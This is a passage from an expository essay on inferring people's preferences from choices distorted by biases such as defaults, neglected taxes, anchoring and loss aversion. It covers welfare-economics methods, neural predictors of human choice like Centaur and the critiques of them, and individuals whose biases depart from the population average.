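The data count against the second row. Groups with more consistent employees also had more employees who preferred to join, which suggests that people who follow the default are less keen on the plan. The data do not show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, because that depends on why people stay with a default, and psychological theories disagree about the reason.

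These figures also show how much a population estimate reveals about an individual. Under the four assumptions, an employee who opts out has shown her preference. One who stays enrolled may have wanted to or may have done nothing, and the table implies a probability of 81 percent that she prefers membership if the last row is right, or 90 percent if the second is. Even the higher figure may be wrong for someone who expects to change jobs soon. Employees at this firm kept the employer's contributions only after two years, and Goldin and Reck found that those likely to leave before then more often preferred not to join.

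The first assumption could fail if employees took the default as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did, because employees who had joined under the old policy would then have moved their contributions to the new default rate, and they did not.

The third assumption raises a deeper problem for using shared errors. If present bias stops some employees from joining under either policy, their choices are consistent, so the method counts them as preferring not to save. It can detect only mistakes that change with the frame, so a mistake that everybody made under every frame would look like a firm preference.

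### Taxes left off the price tag

American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so shoppers who look only at the tag buy things that cost more than they expected. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, measured how fully 2,998 shoppers took the tax into account. In each of two rounds, shoppers stated the highest tag price at which they would buy each of 20 household products. The first round had no tax, the usual local tax or three times the local tax, and the second had none. Some shoppers received $20 and had one of their decisions carried out.

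The weight a shopper gives the tax is

θ = (highest tag price without tax − highest tag price with tax) / tax

If a $1 tax lowers the highest tag price a shopper will accept by 25 cents, θ is 0.25. Someone who takes the tax fully into account has a θ of 1. Even when neither round had a tax, shoppers' offers fell by 42 cents on average between the two rounds, so Taubinsky and Rees-Jones subtracted this drop.

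Shoppers mostly left taxes out of their decisions, giving an average weight of 0.25 to ordinary taxes and 0.48 to triple taxes. Ignorance of the rates hardly explains this, since their average guess at their local rate was 7.05 percent and the true average was 7.32 percent.

They also differed greatly. After the experiment, shoppers said whether they would have offered higher tag prices in the first round if there had been no tax. Their answers predicted how they had behaved under ordinary taxes:

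| Answer | Share of shoppers | Average weight on the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6% | 1.10 |
| Maybe a little | 56% | 0.44 |
| No | 38% | −0.17 (too close to zero to distinguish from it) |

Suppose a shopper will accept a tag price of up to $10 on a product with $1 of tax. The product is worth $10 + θ to her, where θ is the share of the tax she takes into account. That is about $11 if she counts the tax in full and $10 if she ignores it. An observer who assumed the average θ of 0.25 would put it at $10.25. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones had hoped to use each shopper's 20 decisions to separate true differences in θ from noise, but the noise was too great. Shoppers' answers to a single question about their own behaviour sorted them better. This suggests that many people know roughly how they err, which is encouraging for anyone who can ask them.

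A stable correction would also have to allow for the size of the tax, since shoppers gave more weight to larger taxes. For some people, the correction would go in the wrong direction. Morrison and Taubinsky, in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, found that some shoppers consistently react too little to taxes and others too much, and that both errors shrink when more money is at stake.

### Equal sales, unequal harm

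A government that wants to know how much damage a tax does might seem to need only the average. An invented case shows why it needs more. A product costs $10 to make and has a tag price of $10, plus $1 of tax. One hundred shoppers value it at amounts spread evenly between $10 and $11. The tax does economic damage when it puts off somebody who values the product at more than it costs to make. (Money that the government collects is not lost, because someone else can use it.)

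If every shopper gives the tax a weight of 0.25, the 25 who value the product at less than $10.25 stay away. They lose an average of 12.5 cents of benefit each, or $3.13 in total. If instead a quarter of the shoppers count the tax in full and the rest ignore it, 25 again stay away, but their valuations are spread over the whole range, so they lose an average of 50 cents each, or $12.50 in total. Some of them value the product at nearly $11, while some of the people paying $11 value it at barely more than $10.

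Average attention and total sales are the same in both cases, but the damage is four times as large in the second, so sales records alone cannot show how large the damage is. Using a cautious lower bound for how much θ varies, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones calculated that real differences between shoppers make the damage from ordinary taxes more than three times as large as it would be if every shopper had the average θ.

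They could do this calculation because the experiment included a condition in which they trusted people's choices, which Olga's observer lacked. They took the offers without tax as showing what the products were worth and treated the offers with tax as suspect. This follows an approach that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out in 2009.

### Judging welfare from choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel wanted to judge welfare without first having to say what people really want. Their approach compares a person's choices among the same options under different frames. It counts one option as better for her than another if she never picks the second when the first is available, and it draws no conclusion where her choices conflict. Suppose the most Olga will pay for a bottle of wine varies from $10 to $30, depending on the anchor. She gains by buying it at $8 and loses by buying it at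 $35, but the approach gives no answer for prices between $10 and $30.

The economist can then narrow the range by discarding suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel require evidence from outside the choices that they are suspect, for example that the buyer did not notice part of the price. Such evidence is easy to find with taxes. With pensions, neither enrollment form obviously produces the more trustworthy choices, so Goldin and Reck turned to employees whose choices did not depend on the form. With anchors, a buyer who is asked a question that mentions no number may still start from a price she happened to see earlier.

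This caution makes the approach hard to refute but often unhelpful, because it doesn't determine which option is better in most of the choices people argue about. Like Goldin and Reck's method, it also treats a mistake as a real preference if someone makes it under every frame.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in papers from 2007 and 2008 that economists can say more if they are open about their assumptions. In an example similar to theirs, a fair coin has landed tails three times. Ruth can have a ticket that pays $10 if the next toss is heads or one that pays $11 if it is tails, and she chooses heads. She may believe that heads is due, or she may understand the odds and value money more if the coin lands heads. Her choice fits both explanations, and so would any number of similar choices.

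If we assume that she values money equally however the coin lands, which hardly anyone would dispute, her choice reveals a false belief about the coin. Kőszegi and Rabin thus argue that we can't call a choice a mistake without assuming something about what a person could want, but that a weak assumption can be enough to reveal both the mistake and the preference behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would later imply that we need such assumptions to identify mistakes in behaviour in general.

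### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the whole project in 2016. In their view, behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences, and see their own job as removing the distortion. The three critics call this preference purification and argue that psychology gives no reason to believe the inner agent exists.

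They discuss a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, cake or fruit. A customer with unlimited attention, knowledge and powers of reasoning, but otherwise like the rest of us, may still want cake more because he saw it first. He has made no error of logic or fact, so correcting his errors would leave him with a preference that depends on the display. Economists who say he "really" prefers fruit have added something that did not come from his reasoning.

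The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied the same year that purification does not require an inner agent. We can say that somebody chose badly because she was misinformed or distracted, and ask what she would have chosen if she hadn't been, without supposing that a perfectly rational being lives inside her. Bernheim, also in 2016, defended his approach on similar grounds. It discards choices in which a person misunderstood what she would get, and her remaining preferences can still conflict.

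These replies work well for taxes. A shopper who thinks she is paying $10 and pays $11 is wrong about a fact, and she would probably agree if someone showed her the receipt. The replies work much less well for Olga's wine or for the cafeteria. Olga knew exactly how much she was offering and what she would get for it. An observer can tell her that her digits influenced her offer, but there may be no offer she would have made without any such influence.

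Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of trying to satisfy corrected preferences. This respects people whose tastes would look like errors to an economist. But someone still has to make some decisions that affect their welfare, such as which food goes at the front of the cafeteria and which option is the default on the pension form.

### A bias that everyone shares may still be a taste

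Economists disagree more about whether loss aversion is a mistake than about whether neglecting taxes is. Suppose, contrary to the surveys, that everyone had a loss aversion of exactly 2, and that an observer knew this. Tom is indifferent to a coin flip in which he would either win $100 or lose his guitar. If his loss aversion is a mistake, the guitar is worth $50 to him, by the simple calculation used earlier for Grace. If losing things really is twice as bad for him as gaining them is good, losing the guitar would be as bad as gaining $100 would be good. Tom's assistant, offered $80 for the guitar, should sell it in the first case and refuse in the second.

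More data about other people would not help the assistant, because it already knows the bias perfectly and the bias is the same for everyone. The assistant knows from the prior how Tom turns his feelings about gains and losses into choices, but not whether those feelings are part of what he values.

In 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported experiments in which people expected losing money to affect them more than winning the same amount would, but found losing easier to bear than they had predicted. If this is generally true, loss aversion is partly a false forecast, and correcting it is more like correcting for a forgotten tax. But this argument works only if what matters is how people feel afterwards. Tom may care about keeping his grandfather's guitar for reasons that have little to do with how he would feel without it.

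Armstrong and Mindermann's point that agreement about irrationality rests on shared normative assumptions applies here, but people share some of these assumptions much more widely than others. Almost nobody would defend forgetting a tax or letting random digits set a price, while thoughtful people disagree about whether loss aversion is a mistake. An observer who wants to correct choices therefore needs to know how common a bias is and, separately, how many people consider it a mistake.

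Economists have begun to collect the second kind of fact. In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to obey. They then showed participants where their choices between lotteries had broken those rules, and let them change either the choices or the rules. Many people endorsed the standard rules and changed their choices to fit. This supports treating such inconsistencies as errors by the participants' own standards, although a revision is itself a choice, made while an experimenter is pointing out a conflict. The procedure would also find no conflict to show Tom, because refusing to part with a guitar for $80 breaks no rule of consistency.

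## Models trained on many people's choices

Economists correct for known biases, such as anchoring or forgetting a tax, but a neural network trained on enough choices can find patterns that nobody has described. The best networks now predict what people do in experiments better than most psychological theories do. To serve as a population prior, such a network would also have to separate people's mistakes from their values.

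### Learning from theories, then from people

For a long time researchers had too little data to train networks this way. Entrants in a 2015 competition had data on 60 choices between gambles and had to predict what share of people would pick each gamble in 30 others. An ordinary neural network, given only the payoffs and probabilities, was typically off by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a psychological theory called BEAST. BEAST starts from a gamble's average payoff and adds four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

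In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce the predictions of BEAST, a theory-based model, on about 100,000 invented problems. They then adjusted the network slightly using the real choices. After this adjustment, its typical error was 7 points, lower than the competition winner's. They call the network trained on BEAST's predictions a cognitive model prior because it starts close to human behaviour and needs only small corrections.

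The theory helps less as data accumulate. Bourgin and colleagues later collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. With 1 percent of the training data, the network that had first learned from BEAST was wrong by about 13 points, and one with no earlier training was wrong by about 20. With all the data, both were wrong by just under 10.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 such problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier study. They trained networks that had to satisfy the assumptions of a particular theory but could otherwise take any form. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

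| What the network could do | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Distort amounts of money | 81.4% |
| Distort amounts and probabilities, as in prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Use all the information about both gambles in any way | 84.8% |
| Choose between versions of the classic theories, depending on the problem | 84.2% |

People value a gamble differently depending on the other gamble on offer, and prospect theory left out this context. The last model in the table has two value functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion. It also has two ways of weighting probabilities, one accurate and one that exaggerates small chances. For each problem, it calculates from both gambles how to mix the two value functions and the two weightings. The largest and smallest outcomes, and how much the outcomes vary, best predict which value function it uses. If one gamble is better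 whatever happens, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will notice.

Loss aversion therefore seems to depend on the choice as well as the person, so a measurement from one kind of gamble may not hold for another. The better theory also improved predictions for individuals only a little. After Peterson and colleagues adjusted the model to each participant, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. Some of the remaining error is presumably noise that no model could predict.

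Networks have had similar success when people must anticipate one another. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and its network predicted choices better than the leading theories.

### Centaur

Each of these networks handles one kind of decision. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build one model, Centaur, for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They first presented it in a 2024 preprint.

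The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a large amount of text. They then rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain English transcripts and named the collection Psych-101. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and each choice and its result. Psych-101 covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in tasks that include gambling, memory, learning categories and planning.

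The training left Llama's own parameters alone and added a small set of new ones, 0.15 percent as many. It adjusted these to reduce the average log loss on people's responses:

−(1/T) · Σₜ log P(choiceₜ | instructions, everything before choice t)

Here T is the number of choices. The model's input included the instructions and results, but only its predictions of human responses counted towards the loss. Training made one pass through the data and took five days on a single graphics processor. The preprint also reports a check for whether Llama had already memorised the experiments, which found no sign of it.

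Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing, along with some experiments unlike those in the training data. The table converts their log losses into the typical probability that each model assigned to what a participant did. The percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
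| A familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model once to all participants, while psychologists usually fit a model to each person separately. Centaur adapts to people by using their earlier choices, much as a hierarchical model would, which is desirable in a population prior.

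Centaur also seems to have learned something specific to humans. In one study, participants tried to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Given the same task, Centaur predicted people correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player 35 percent. The participants had also found people easier to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up on things that matter in human cognition.

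### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

A model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose someone presses the left button 50 times and then, when it stops giving rewards, presses the right button 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate choices, starting from a left press, it produces only left presses, even after the rewards stop.

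Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. They gave it a choice between two options that paid out 80 and 20 percent of the time, and swapped the payout rates after 50 trials. When Centaur had to rely on its own earlier choices, it adjusted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted choices less well but adjusted to the swap better.

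They found another discrepancy in the horizon task, which was part of Centaur's training. Participants choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine early makes more sense with six choices, and people do it more often then. Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do in this task and earned similar rewards. The two results may be compatible, because a model can earn as much as people do without changing its choices for the same reasons. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training, both in predicting people and in behaving like them. It persisted far more often than people do with sorting rules that had stopped working.

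Other critics asked how much Centaur relies on the instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* tested it with crucial information missing, and it still predicted choices much better than the psychological models. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on four of the tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four when the instructions were removed, and also when they were replaced with an instruction to always answer J. When only the sequence of the participant's responses remained, it still beat them on two.

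The order to answer J is the least convincing of these tests. The transcript showed the participant ignoring that order, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. The bare sequences are more troubling because they show that habits such as repeating or alternating responses can account for much of Centaur's success, and these habits reveal little about what a participant was trying to achieve. Centaur did predict better with the full transcript, so it makes some use of the context.

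Centaur also lacks limits that every person has. According to the University of Bristol, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science magazine reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software. It Is Alive!* (2025). An observer who relied on Centaur for an account of bounded planning could easily overestimate people's memory by a wide margin. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model has not faced severe tests, and that even if it behaved like a person, psychologists would still lack an explanation of that behaviour.

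Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur's success as evidence that it works like the mind, since many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of one planning task without training them on it. In some comparisons, these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

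Centaur's creators have said little in public about these criticisms. Live Science sent them questions about one critical study and had received no answer when it published its article. In their paper, they acknowledge that the data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich people and neglect differences between individuals.

### Adding a goal to a predictor

Psychologists mostly want to know whether Centaur explains the mind. Someone inferring values needs something else from it, a planner that accepts different reward functions. What Centaur supplies is

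P(choice | situation, the person's earlier choices)

which is a policy. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even a perfect version would rule out no reward function. Better prediction need not help even in practice, since the version of Shah and colleagues' method that best predicted their simulated walkers recovered almost none of the reward.

Suppose Hugo has one choice left in the horizon task. He picks the machine he knows less about, although it has paid less so far. He can't use anything he learns from it, because he has no more choices to make. Centaur might correctly predict that 20 percent of people would do the same, but that prediction doesn't show whether Hugo made a mistake or was curious about the machine.

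One way to add a reward function is to describe it in the instructions, so that the model serves as a planner. The observer could first tell the model that the participant only wants points, and then instead that he mainly wants to learn about both machines. If the model gave Hugo's choice a probability of 20 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, the choice would triple the odds that he was curious.

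The inference depends on the accuracy of those two probabilities, and the tests with missing and misleading instructions give reason to doubt it. A model that predicts much the same behaviour regardless of the instructions can't be used to distinguish between goals. Researchers could test this by paying some people for points and others for identifying the better-paying machine, then comparing each group's behaviour with the model's predictions for that goal.

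Such a test would still assume that people want what the experimenter pays them for. Some participants mainly want to finish. Bourgin and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen in more than 80 percent of trials. If these people were clicking through to get paid, their choices served that goal well and would look like errors only to someone who assumed they cared about the gambles. Researchers can't rely on a network trained on the choices to judge which goal a participant had.

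### Finding error models with a predictor's help

A predictor can still help researchers discover error models. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each one. Some experts were more reliable than others.

They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had picked a product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a mixture, which gives each product the score

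σ · (x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Each x is 1 if that expert approves and 0 if not, with the most reliable expert first. The weight σ (between 0 and 1, and not a noise level here) describes how much more a person trusts the better experts. People then choose by noisy rationality.

If only the best expert approves of one kettle and only the two worst approve of another, the first kettle scores 1 whatever σ is. The second scores 0.7 for someone with a σ of 0.8, who therefore tends to buy the first, and 1.19 for someone with a σ of 0.5, who tends to buy the second. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the mixture scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the strict rule 181.7.

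The formula is much closer to a usable error model than Centaur. An observer can estimate σ for one shopper and compare it with how much trust the experts deserve. The observer still has to assume that the shopper wants the better kettle.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this work. AI agents propose theories and design experiments, and Centaur simulates 25 participants in each of 50 experiments. The study then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans. Testing on real people matters because a theory built on Centaur's choices could explain Centaur's peculiarities instead of human behavior. Other projects, including *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), look for simpler models from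 the start.

A predictor could also flag unusual responses. If it gives a choice a probability of 2 percent, an assistant has a good reason to ask the person about it before acting. A long run of such choices would suggest that the population prior doesn't fit that person. But an unusual choice may be right for someone with unusual tastes, and the predictor would miss mistakes that nearly everyone makes. It would also fail to flag a person whose values and planner are both reversed, because their behaviour would look ordinary.

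### Whether simulated people differ enough

Researchers might also have a model simulate a population and build a prior from the simulated people. The prior would then depend on how much those people differ from one another.

The observer who gave equal weight to Grace's own choices and the population average shows why. Suppose he had estimated the variation between people from a simulation in which they differed half as much as real people do. His estimate of the variance would be a quarter of its true size, so he would give her own choices a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same as if he had thrown away three quarters of them, and he would undervalue her guitar even more.

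The evidence that Centaur captures differences between people is mixed. In the horizon task, the standard deviation of its rewards was 2.89, close to the 2.90 for people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck and random choices would make even identical simulated people earn different amounts. Binz and colleagues' result from a planning task is more informative. Some people in that task repeat what worked and others think through how the task is structured, and Centaur's simulated runs included both types and mixtures of the two. An earlier study, *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, also found that a language model's internal representations contained enough information to model individual participants.

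But variation doesn't always resemble the differences between people. When Namazova and colleagues looked at single runs of their task with the swapped options, some got stuck on one option and others seemed to choose at random.

General-purpose language models have often shown too little variation in their answers. Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, in place of the participants. They could not analyse the results of six because the model gave the same or nearly the same answer every time. Later models are far more capable, but a lack of capability may not have caused the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) attributes it to the stage of training that turns a language model into a useful assistant.

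Psych-101 mostly left out facts such as age and personality, so Centaur could learn about a participant only from the transcript of one session. An obvious remedy is to record more about each person. Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, covers 208,021 participants and includes details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) pairs 2.9 million responses from nationally representative studies with descriptions of the 400,491 people who gave them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) treats predicting an individual and simulating a population as separate tasks, each with its own evaluation.

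Giving models personal information has helped only partly so far. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans by giving language models each person's answers to many earlier questions. They compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins' answers varied less than the people's, and the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to 4 percent of the variation. The detailed personal data made the twins better at capturing how people differ from one another, but not much better at predicting any one person's exact answer. The twins were also more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate.

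## People whose errors fall outside the common pattern

The comparison of digital twins with real people showed whom the twins predicted badly, but not how those people choose differently. Psychologists have studied some groups that differ in a specific way, showing a common error much less than most people do, or not at all. An observer who corrects these groups' choices for that error introduces a mistake.

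### Framing and decoys in autism

The best-studied group is autistic adults. In one common task, a participant receives £50 and must either take a sure amount or gamble for the full £50. The sure amount is sometimes described as "keep £20" and sometimes as "lose £30". The two descriptions mean the same thing, but people gamble more often when they read "lose". The framing effect is the difference in how often someone gambles under the two descriptions.

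*Explaining enhanced logical consistency during decision making in autism* (De Martino, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) found a smaller framing effect in autistic participants. Physiological measurements suggested that these participants weren't using the emotional context when they decided. The sample was small, with 14 autistic people and 15 others reported in an earlier conference abstract on the work, *Enhanced Rationality & Behavioral Invariance in Autism* (Harrison, De Martino and colleagues, 2008).

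Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016), in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, repeated the task with 20 autistic people and 20 others. The autistic group clearly showed the effect, but it was again smaller than in the other group. Psychologists measure such differences with d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Shah, Catmur and Bird estimated d at 3.62 in the 2008 study, large enough to detect with four people per group. In their own study it was 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 1.44.

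People choosing between a USB drive with more capacity and one that lasts longer tend to favour whichever is shown with a decoy, a third drive that is slightly worse than it in both respects. In a larger study, *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017) showed 90 autistic adults and 212 others ten pairs of products, each pair once with a decoy for one product and once with a decoy for the other. Autistic participants more often chose the same product both times. They also switched to follow the decoy less often, though this difference was small. The pattern was weaker in a second comparison, between people from the general population with many autistic traits and those with few.

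The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the autistic or high-trait group shows the pattern more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other group. The conversion assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Pattern | Participants in the two groups | d | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller framing effect (2008) | 14 and 15 | 3.62 | 99% |
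| Smaller framing effect (2016) | 20 and 20 | 0.80 | 71% |
| More consistent choices despite decoys (2017) | 90 and 212 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Fewer switches that follow the decoy (2017) | 90 and 212 | 0.26 | 57% |
| More consistent choices, many against few autistic traits (2017) | 194 and 176 | 0.31 | 59% |

The later figures suggest two groups that overlap a great deal, not the two separate kinds of decision-maker that the 2008 figure suggests. Knowing a person's diagnosis therefore helps only a little in predicting how strongly wording or decoys influence them.

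Autistic participants' greater consistency in the decoy study might have come partly from paying closer attention. The comparison group, drawn from a market-research panel, more often picked the decoy itself, even though a better product was on the screen. But autistic participants were still more consistent when Farmer and colleagues excluded those choices and adjusted for age, gender and cognitive ability.

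Autistic people are not simply better at choosing. Farmer, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of autism on information sampling during decision-making*, tracked the eye movements of 35 autistic and 35 other adults as they chose between flats. With two or three facts about each flat, the groups behaved alike. With five or seven, the autistic participants decided faster and looked at less of the information. They seemed to narrow the choice down sooner, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An observer who assumed that an autistic tenant had weighed everything might conclude that she doesn't mind noise, when she never looked at the information about noise. The researchers also note that the framing result may depend on the exact procedure. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* reports that autistic people describe "freezing" and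 exhaustion over everyday decisions.

Still, reduced susceptibility has turned up in other tasks. Bar-Ilan University's *Your Brain Is Probably Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2026) describes research in which participants chose between shapes whose position on the screen had nothing to do with the reward. Many went back to the side that had just been rewarded, even after being told to ignore position. People who reported an autism diagnosis did this significantly less.

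### Correcting an error that isn't there

Suppose that framing has no effect on Leo, who slightly prefers safe amounts to gambles. When the screen says "keep £20", he takes the money 60 percent of the time, so the log odds are 0.4. An observer who has read about framing assumes that this wording adds 0.6 to everyone's log odds (an invented figure) and subtracts it:

0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

The observer concludes that Leo would rather gamble. A savings service that acted on this conclusion would put his money into riskier investments than he wants. An observer who had never heard of framing would have inferred his preference correctly.

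Knowing that Leo is autistic would help if the observer had a separate average for autistic people. If that average were 0.3, the corrected figure would be 0.1, which at least has the right sign. But this smaller correction would not be enough for the many autistic people on whom the wording has its usual effect.

### Missing and exaggerated loss aversion

*Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), also led by De Martino, describes two people whose amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, was damaged on both sides of the brain. They responded normally to a gamble's average payoff and risk, but showed much less loss aversion than matched controls. An observer who assumed a typical loss aversion of 2 would misread them as badly as he misread Grace and her guitar.

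Someone who lacks one common error may well have another. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition in which the amygdala degenerates. Brain scans had linked the amygdala to framing, so the researchers expected a reduced effect. The patients showed the ordinary framing effect, but gambled more than other people overall. Two patients in each study are too few to show how common such combinations are, but enough to show that an observer shouldn't infer "no biases" from "no loss aversion".

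Other conditions raise or lower loss aversion. In *Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence*, Genauck, Quester and colleagues (2017) found less loss aversion in 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people with alcohol dependence than in 17 healthy people. *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* reports greater loss aversion in patients who had attempted suicide.

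Nearly all these people show a familiar error more or less strongly than average, and their choices can reveal this. For example, someone who regularly accepts coin flips that win $20 or lose $15 is not weighing losses twice as heavily as gains. An unusual way of choosing is much harder to detect when it produces ordinary behaviour.

### A smoker and three refusals

Vera smokes every day. Perhaps she wants to quit but keeps giving in to temptation, or perhaps she likes smoking and has no wish to stop. An observer believes that most smokers want to quit, so he starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of temptation. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Both explanations give a 98 percent chance that she smokes on any particular day. After 1,000 days of smoking, the odds are

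9 × (0.98 / 0.98)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9

and he has learned nothing about what she wants.

A long record can also mislead him. If his model of temptation were slightly off and predicted 97 percent instead of 98, that error alone would leave him more than 3,000 to 1 sure, after the same 1,000 days, that Vera likes smoking. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models, give a similar example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes their actual goal could do better, but small mistakes in its details might push it below 99 percent, and comparing predictions would then favour the wrong account of their values.

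Now the observer offers Vera a bank card that blocks cigarette purchases. Say that a smoker who wants to quit would refuse it with probability 0.4, and one who likes smoking with probability 0.95. Vera refuses on three occasions:

9 × (0.4 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.67

The odds are now about 0.67 to 1, so it is more likely than not that she likes smoking. He has learned more from three refusals than from 1,000 days of cigarettes. If she had accepted the first time, the odds would have gone up to 108 to 1. The card is informative because the two kinds of smoker respond to it differently, as Beth and Dev would to ordering lunch a month ahead.

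The calculation treats Vera's refusals as independent, and they may not be. If she refuses for one lasting reason, three refusals are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds should be 3.8 to 1. For example, she may want to quit but distrust devices of this kind. Suppose that the observer had allowed for this at the start, keeping the overall odds at 9 to 1, and that distrustful smokers also refuse with probability 0.95.

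| Explanation | At the start | After 3 refusals | After 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, open to devices | 80% | 23% | Under 0.1% |
| Wants to quit, distrusts devices | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Likes smoking | 10% | 38% | 50% |

After Vera refuses the card ten times, an observer who has considered distrust thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't want to quit. An observer who hadn't thought of distrust would put the odds at over 600 to 1 that she doesn't. Offering the card again can't show whether she refuses out of distrust or because she likes cigarettes. Inviting her to a stop-smoking group might, but an observer has no particular reason to try that unless he has already thought of distrust.

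### When a biased person acts like an unbiased one

In Biechy and colleagues' model, a user learns by trying options but misperceives some of the results, and the observer sees only her choices. They prove that some biases are undetectable, as Vera's wishes were during the 1,000 days, but that a planned intervention can expose others.

A fixed bias distorts her perception in the same way whatever she believes. She perceives a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability

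ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed at the rates ν.

This bias can make the worse option look better, although it didn't for the person in the earlier section who missed half her successes. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, so the user gets most results backwards. An option that works 80 percent of the time seems to her to work 40 percent of the time, and one that works 60 percent of the time seems to work 50 percent of the time. She therefore tends to choose the worse option, and an observer would naturally infer that it serves her better. A classifier trained to detect this bias from records of 500 choices was right 50 percent of the time about which users had it, no better than chance.

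The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and learn and choose by the same rule. It also assumes that the observer does not see results. In the simulations, an observer who did see them could gradually tell biased users from unbiased ones.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model she always notices a success, but notices a failure with probability at most

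C(1 − m)ᵖ

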